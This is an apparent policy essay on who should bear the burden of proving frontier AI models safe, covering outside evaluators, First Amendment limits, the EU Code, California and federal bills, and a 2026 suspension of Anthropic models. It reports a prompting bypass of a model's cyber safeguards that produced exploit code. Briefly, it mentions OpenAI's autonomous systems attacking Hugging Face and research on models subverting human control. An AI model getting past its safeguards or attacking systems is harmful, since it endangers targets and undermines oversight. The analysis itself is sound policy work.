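People often defend placing the burden of proof on developers with the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong one. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992, contains a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This allows a government to act on incomplete evidence but does not specify who bears the burden of proof. The strong form places it on the proponent of an activity, which is forbidden until the proponent shows that it is harmless.

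The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, because inaction carries risks too. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. Releasing it might help criminals attack hospitals, but delaying it might leave hospitals with flaws it would have helped them fix. Nobody can prove either option harmless, so the strong form rules out both. In Sunstein's view, the strong form seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

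Delaying a model's release can also hide risks from the public. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from companies' internal use of their models. She said extra barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would keep the models from the public and independent experts for longer.

Conditional release avoids the paralysis because it tolerates some risk. It can also account for the harm from delay, either in the limit itself or in B, the harm from a false block. The precautionary argument then depends on the size of F. If a mistake could kill a million people and nobody could reverse it, F is enormous, and the developer should need strong evidence even if delay is harmful. The argument is much weaker for a model whose worst plausible misuse is a wave of spam. Toner's objection is harder to answer with a rule that covers only release,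 which is a reason to let outsiders examine models while companies are still using them internally.

### Who produces the evidence in practice

Most evidence about AI models comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them, which leaves the company to make the main case for safety.

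Outside evaluators have usually worked on terms set by the company. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol done under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated the data. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

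Evaluators can distort the evidence further when the company they evaluate pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, though it would be hard to assign evaluators at random while so few are qualified.

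Government testers do not depend on developers for income, but so far they have depended on them for access to models. According to Loesel, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has done voluntary pre-release testing of models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* points out that the UK's AISI also reviews models only if companies agree. The June order may strengthen the government's position. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

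Late in 2026, two companies began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might help. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot check how the company monitors its own use of the model or catch problems that arise early in training. According to Apollo, tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face.

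Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

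Three weeks later, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. It allowed METR to disclose the redactions and describe the important ones. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

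OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

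Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and may not publish results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

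Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

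*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a more basic criticism, that METR has close social ties to AI companies and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The examiners who work inside banks, to whom Anthropic has compared its evaluators, represent a government that can give the banks orders. METR cannot stop a release, though it can embarrass a company by publishing a bad finding, which may be a real deterrent.

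The new arrangements therefore change who produces some of the evidence but not who loses when it is inconclusive, because the developer still decides whether to release the model. If the developer had the burden of proof, a regulator could disregard any claim whose evidence the developer refused to show it. The developer could still keep trade secrets from the public and its competitors, but it would not be able to release the model if it withheld them from the regulator.

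### Whether approval restrains speech

In the United States, a law requiring approval before a model's release might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules or orders that block speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Whether an approval rule is a prior restraint depends partly on whether AI models involve speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided.

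Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They think it probably also protects text that a person creates with a model, which they regard as an amplified form of the user's own speech. An article in *Lawfare* takes the same view of weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for broader protection because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because a company's choices about training data and guardrails are editorial decisions.

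Mark and Scher expect that if a court found that an approval rule restricted speech, it would treat the rule as an administrative prior restraint, a kind of licensing system that can be lawful. To be lawful, the rule would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would bear the burden of justifying a refusal. That burden conflicts with conditional release, under which the developer may not release the model if the evidence is inconclusive. Congress could still make developers produce the evidence, but an agency that refused a release might have to show a court that the model was too dangerous.

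The conflict may be avoidable. Mark and Scher say that these safeguards are unnecessary if a court considers the rule content-neutral, meaning that it does not single out particular ideas or topics. The government would then have to show only that the rule was substantially related to an important interest. Requiring a test of whether a model can break into a computer network might count as content-neutral. A rule that required filters on text about biological weapons looks more like a restriction on content. To defend a restriction on content, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

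Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes meet this stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The risk that a model helps terrorists build a biological weapon resembles that case. Mark and Scher concede that some judges may find the risk of losing human control over AI too abstract.

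They also warn that outright bans on development would come close to a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A judge might see a suspension with no stated way to end it as a ban, which is another reason for a law to specify what evidence would lift the suspension.

Mark (2025) presents the analysis in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a starting point for future work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. A law that only required developers to disclose their evidence might have the same problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that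 state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and identify California as an early test case.

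## What laws and bills require before release

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but none makes release conditional on acceptable risk. Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The EU has a code of practice under which developers promise not to release a model until they have found its risk acceptable. Several American bills would let the government, rather than the developer, decide whether the risk is acceptable.

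### The European code, step by step

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, but it doesn't specify how. The AI Office's *Code of Practice*, published in final form in July 2025, provides a method. Independent experts drafted it for the Office, which is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Commitment 4 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets the condition for release. Under this commitment and the ones around it, a developer follows six steps.

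1. The developer identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. The list must include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.
2. For each of those four, it defines measurable tiers. These have to refer to the model's capabilities, though the developer may add estimates of risk, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
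3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and it justifies that method.
4. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with its criteria, leaving a safety margin.
5. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
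6. Before release, it writes a report for the AI Office that justifies the decision in detail and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The third step requires a company to demonstrate that its safeguards would keep the risk at a level it tolerates. Stelling and colleagues looked for such a demonstration in 12 company frameworks and found none. The Code also requires a judgement of overall risk, so a developer cannot pass merely because each hazard looks small on its own. Under the fifth step, a developer must act even if the risk is acceptable today, if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

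The Code is much less definite about numbers. It requires an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't specify its size. In the earlier example, the capability threshold was a 15% success rate among novices. A developer whose model raised novices to 12% would pass with a margin of two percentage points and fail with a margin of four. The developer chooses both the margin and the criteria, and may express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate". The Code doesn't specify whether a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable.

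NIST's framework leaves developers the same freedom, but a European developer has to defend its choices to a regulator. The developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its own framework within five business days of adopting it. Its report on each model must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, and officials can ask for more. They can use these samples to check whether a model really failed a task or the tester gave up too soon.

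After release, a signatory generally has to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Some American evaluators have obtained worse terms, although the recent American arrangements also cover models that nobody outside the company can use.

In the preamble, signatories recognise the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The only consequence they accept there is that they should consider current trends in AI development and use when they identify risks. Commitment 4 is more decisive when the evidence is inconclusive. It lets a developer proceed only after determining that the risk is acceptable, so a developer that cannot tell may not proceed.

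### What the AI Office can do

Signing the Code is voluntary. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company that signs could still be prosecuted.

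Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under these rules, a developer has to submit a report but can release its model without waiting for officials to approve it. If officials find the reasoning poor, they have to intervene after release, which may be too late if the model's weights are already public. The developer therefore has to produce the evidence and is also the first to judge whether it is good enough.

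How often officials catch a bad judgement will depend partly on how many officials there are. In a statement about the AI Office's code, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to have 100 staff. They complained that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They had written the chapter with about 5 to 15 developers in mind, but warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Officials would struggle to check the samples in each report if they had hundreds to read.

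### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

California nearly adopted a stricter rule than the EU's. In August 2024, its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to assess the model before release, put safeguards in place and submit to outside audits. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the system.

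The bill contained no figure for an unreasonable risk. American courts often ask whether somebody could have avoided a harm at a reasonable cost, and in 1947 Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a better filter costs $10 million and would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 million loss. The expected saving is $500,000, so the developer may leave the filter out. If the chance is 1 in 10, the expected saving is $50 million and the developer should install it. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and it is more lenient than the British nuclear rule, under which an operator must sometimes pay more than the expected saving. It also needs a value for P, which is the number that developers find hardest to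 estimate.

SB 1047 also divided the burden of proof between developers and the state. Developers would have had to produce evidence about their models. An earlier version required them to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, but legislators reduced this to a duty of "reasonable care" after companies objected. No official had to approve a release. If the state thought a developer had broken the ban, its attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. An inconclusive test would therefore usually have favoured the developer, even though the bill was worded as a prohibition.

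Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, though he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Critics also argued that the bill's fixed threshold for coverage might come to capture routine development while missing smaller models that had reached dangerous abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These are good reasons to change which models the bill covered, but weaker reasons to drop the ban, which legislators could have kept.

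The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and made the law similar to the one California had adopted three months earlier.

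### Laws that require a published plan

That California law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, and how they review both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and report critical incidents to the state. The law protects employees who raise concerns.

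SB 53 does not specify what a developer must do if its review finds unacceptable risk, but it does require the developer to follow its own framework. A company whose framework promises not to release models above a certain threshold may therefore break the law by releasing one. This gives some legal force to promises like those made in Seoul.

Companies can reduce this exposure by promising less. They may also change their frameworks if they publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. If the law had applied when xAI removed its capability thresholds, the company would probably have had to publish its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in every 18 minutes.

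New York's amended law has a similar design. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws, including the one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI, a conservative think tank, considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

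The point about speed holds for rules with detailed technical thresholds. A legislature that had written a test score into law in 2024 would probably have chosen the wrong test. But progress in AI would not have made the ban in SB 1047 obsolete, because the ban did not mention any particular ability or test. The part of the bill most likely to become outdated was its compute threshold, and SB 53 has the same one.

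Lobbying may be a simpler explanation for the change. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Moses also says that companies consistently underestimate threats in their own risk reports. If so, this is a serious problem for laws that rely on those reports, because the state learns mostly what the company has chosen to measure.

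Moses describes two further laws through which California is trying to bring in outside checks, though neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a class of government-approved auditors. A developer that uses one may cite the audit if it is sued, but the audit does not settle the case. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register, starting in 2029. In September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend, by 16 November, whether to make independent verification mandatory.

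### From disclosure to approval in Congress

Federal proposals have become stricter with each version, while the state laws have become less strict. The first serious federal proposal was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. It combined safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought overriding state laws made it harmful on balance.

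In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took only seven weeks. The bill covered companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, and required transparency and independent assessments. In the release from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of a patchwork of 50 state laws. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules.

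The July text, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It also refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer could reach a high level of mitigation and still have a dangerous model, so the assessment is useful for a release decision only if it also covers the remaining risk.

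Both definitions set a threshold for how severe a harm must be, but not for how likely it must be. A judge or official would have to decide whether a 1 in 100 chance of 51 deaths is "material", and whether a 1 in a million chance is.

Eleven AI bills came out of committee over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two from the following weeks and finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and allow the government to block dangerous models. None of the three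 would override stronger state laws.

FRONTIER remains the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It would allow the government to block a model, but developers would not know in advance what their models had to achieve. People who fear political interference have reason to prefer a published standard, although FRONTIER gives companies more flexibility while the science is unsettled.

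The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills.

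The sponsors defend the legislation in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which is a fair summary of the case for putting the burden of proof on developers. Jacobs says that no industry gets to police itself, and Beyer asks experts for further comments on the text.

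Testing before internal use also addresses Helen Toner's objection that barriers to release do nothing about models that companies use only internally. The draft would also let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models may improve. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. They are more worried about the timetable, because most of the measures, apart from the Secretary's emergency powers, would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. In 2026, AI models went from completing AISI's easier test network to completing its hardest one in only about eight months.

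Senator Adam Schiff introduced the third bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it is the only one of the three that is plainly a licensing system. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under FRONTIER. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had argued in September for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies and for a law requiring all companies to accept them. It cited Congress's failure to regulate social media.

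Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Even people who dislike licensing could see that as a point in its favour, because a statute could at least reduce the uncertainty that the Center for Data Innovation complained of. The Center also complained that approval slows innovation without improving safety, and that complaint applies fully to MONITOR.

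### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft and reported on it on 16 October, in a story summarised by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to issue the block (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026).

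The word "imminent" in the draft is likely to matter more than the 50 casualties and the billion dollars that reports concentrated on. Those thresholds are not very hard to meet. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. The model discussed earlier added 4 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths. Such an attack would be far above the draft's threshold for severity, but no particular attack is on its way, and on these figures the model would cause about one every 2,500 years. A judge who gave "imminent" its usual meaning would probably let the developer release the model.

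*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one safety advocate was "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the text. An Anthropic spokesperson had earlier told Politico that the bill contained sensible policies the company had publicly advocated since June.

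Neely gives Anthropic some credit, because a test that a court can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles. He also points out that limiting the government's power to block releases does not declare smaller harms acceptable, and that other laws could still deal with them. But he doubts that the company that would face the test should write its first draft, since companies tend to propose tests they can pass.

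The best argument for Anthropic's draft is constitutional. If courts treat required approval as a prior restraint, MONITOR might need rewriting, whereas Anthropic's draft already puts the burden of proof on the government and leaves the decision to a judge. But this also means that the government loses whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

### The texts compared

The table compares the main texts on the five choices that a working rule has to make.

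| Text | What blocks a release | Accepted level of risk | Who must prove what | Who decides | What ends the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No finding that the risk is acceptable | Developer's own criteria, plus a safety margin | Developer justifies release | Developer, though the Commission can intervene | A new assessment that finds the risk acceptable |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Whatever a court finds reasonable | Developer tests; state proves a violation | Developer, then a court | Safeguards that make the risk reasonable |
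| SB 53 (in force) | Only the developer's own framework | Developer's own thresholds | Developer publishes; state proves a violation | Developer | Whatever the framework provides |
| FRONTIER (revised) | A government block on a dangerous model | No binding federal standard | Independent verifiers supply evidence | Commerce Department | A decision by the regulator |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Failing federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Federal standards | Government evaluators test the model | Commerce Department | Meeting the standards |
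| MONITOR | Lack of approval | The regulator's test for approval | Independent verifiers supply evidence | Commerce Department | Approval |
| Anthropic's draft | A court order | None; the trigger only limits the government | Commerce proves a foreseeable, imminent risk | A judge | A decision by the court |

Suppose nobody can tell whether a model would add 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly attack, and the limit lies between the two. Under MONITOR, the developer would wait, because it needs approval and a regulator following the limit could not give it. A developer that followed the EU Code honestly would also wait, but one with a more generous view of its own evidence could release the model and argue with the Commission later. Under SB 53, the developer could release the model unless its own framework forbade it. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department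 would almost certainly lose in court if it challenged the release. Under FRONTIER and SAFE, the outcome would depend on how officials used their powers or wrote the standards.

Of the texts that already apply, only the EU Code requires anyone to conclude that a model's risk is acceptable. None of the bills contains a numerical limit like the FAA's one in a billion. Omitting a limit is defensible while risk estimates are so uncertain, but it leaves the hardest choice, how much risk to accept, to a regulator or the developer instead of elected legislators.

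### Testers and auditors

A condition on release also needs enough people to check that developers meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another blueprint for federal regulation, warns that a release requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If the agency cannot keep up with new models, it must either delay releases or approve them without a proper check. The commentary also questions whether private assessors are needed. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of assessors.

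SAFE follows that advice, while FRONTIER, MONITOR and Anthropic's draft rely on outside organisations. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The payment rule bars companies from paying more for favourable results, but an evaluator who reports bad news may still not get the next contract. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the Indian pollution study, would do more to keep them independent.

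The White House has moved faster than Congress on auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. California's criteria for approving auditors are not due until May 2027, and its compulsory register starts two years after the White House deadline. Developers will therefore be choosing auditors before the state has settled what qualifies an auditor. The White House deadline is also easier to meet than a condition on release, because a company can comply by hiring auditors, whatever they find.

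## How a suspension starts and how it ends

These bills are only proposals, but in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market for 18 days without waiting for Congress. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### From voluntary review to shutdown

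On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary review of the most capable models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the review. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

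The order also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. It set no limit on risk. The classified test is a capability threshold that selects models for review, and the order does not specify what happens if the review goes badly.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, while officials were still designing the review. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The US government and the UK's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the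 government had also approved the release (Freifeld).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company would need a licence "until further notice" to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it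 shut off both models for everyone.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress" (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

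### Two accounts of the same bypass

In his letter, Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details, and the government gave evidence of the bypass only verbally.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. In his account, as Rozenshtein reports it, a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, turning to export controls only when it refused. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

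Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that weaker models could find them too. In its tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same ones. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. If this is right, the shutdown removed very little risk, because those models stayed on the market. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

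Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only a safety margin. It had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A bypass that unlocks routine debugging therefore defeats a safeguard without unlocking anything dangerous.

This is a good argument if the technique could do no more than Amazon's researchers did with it. A determined attacker might have taken it further, and Anthropic, which judged that they could not, wanted its product back. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts from outside the company signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government has not published evidence that the bypass gave users anything they could not get elsewhere.

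The order's scope fits neither account well. A ban on foreign users makes sense as a defence against espionage, but a bypass of Fable's filters would be just as useful to an American criminal. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. If the government objected to foreigners having that level of ability, it could have said so while it was testing the models before 9 June.

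### What ended the shutdown

Anthropic trained a new filter to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may reveal some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If programmers sent Fable 10 million harmless requests a day, and the share wrongly blocked rose from 1% to 1.5%, the filter would block another 50,000 harmless requests a day to stop a technique that, according to Anthropic, posed little danger.

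The 99% figure covers a single technique, so it is weak evidence about the remaining risk. No one publicly stated what failure rate was acceptable for the safeguards, so the figure could not be checked against a public standard. If officials had required 99.9%, the same result could have justified keeping the model offline.

Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". If safeguards that strong were enough, the shutdown was a false block, because Fable 5 already had them on 12 June. Otherwise, the new filter must have made the difference, but the government has not explained what standard the filter met.

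Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, set aside computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared industry standard. These promises may well make later releases safer. But apart from the quick reporting, they have little to do with the risk from Fable 5 and look more like the terms of a settlement than evidence about a model.

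The case therefore included only the middle steps of the loop that conditional release requires. A developer added a safeguard and somebody tested the model again, but nobody set a limit beforehand or compared the result with one afterwards. The public record does not establish that Fable's risk was unacceptable on 12 June, or that it had become acceptable by 30 June. It shows that a developer can block one known technique in less than three weeks.

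### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. It also points out that Commerce could have ended the speculation about its motives by saying publicly what the threat was and what steps were needed to remove it.

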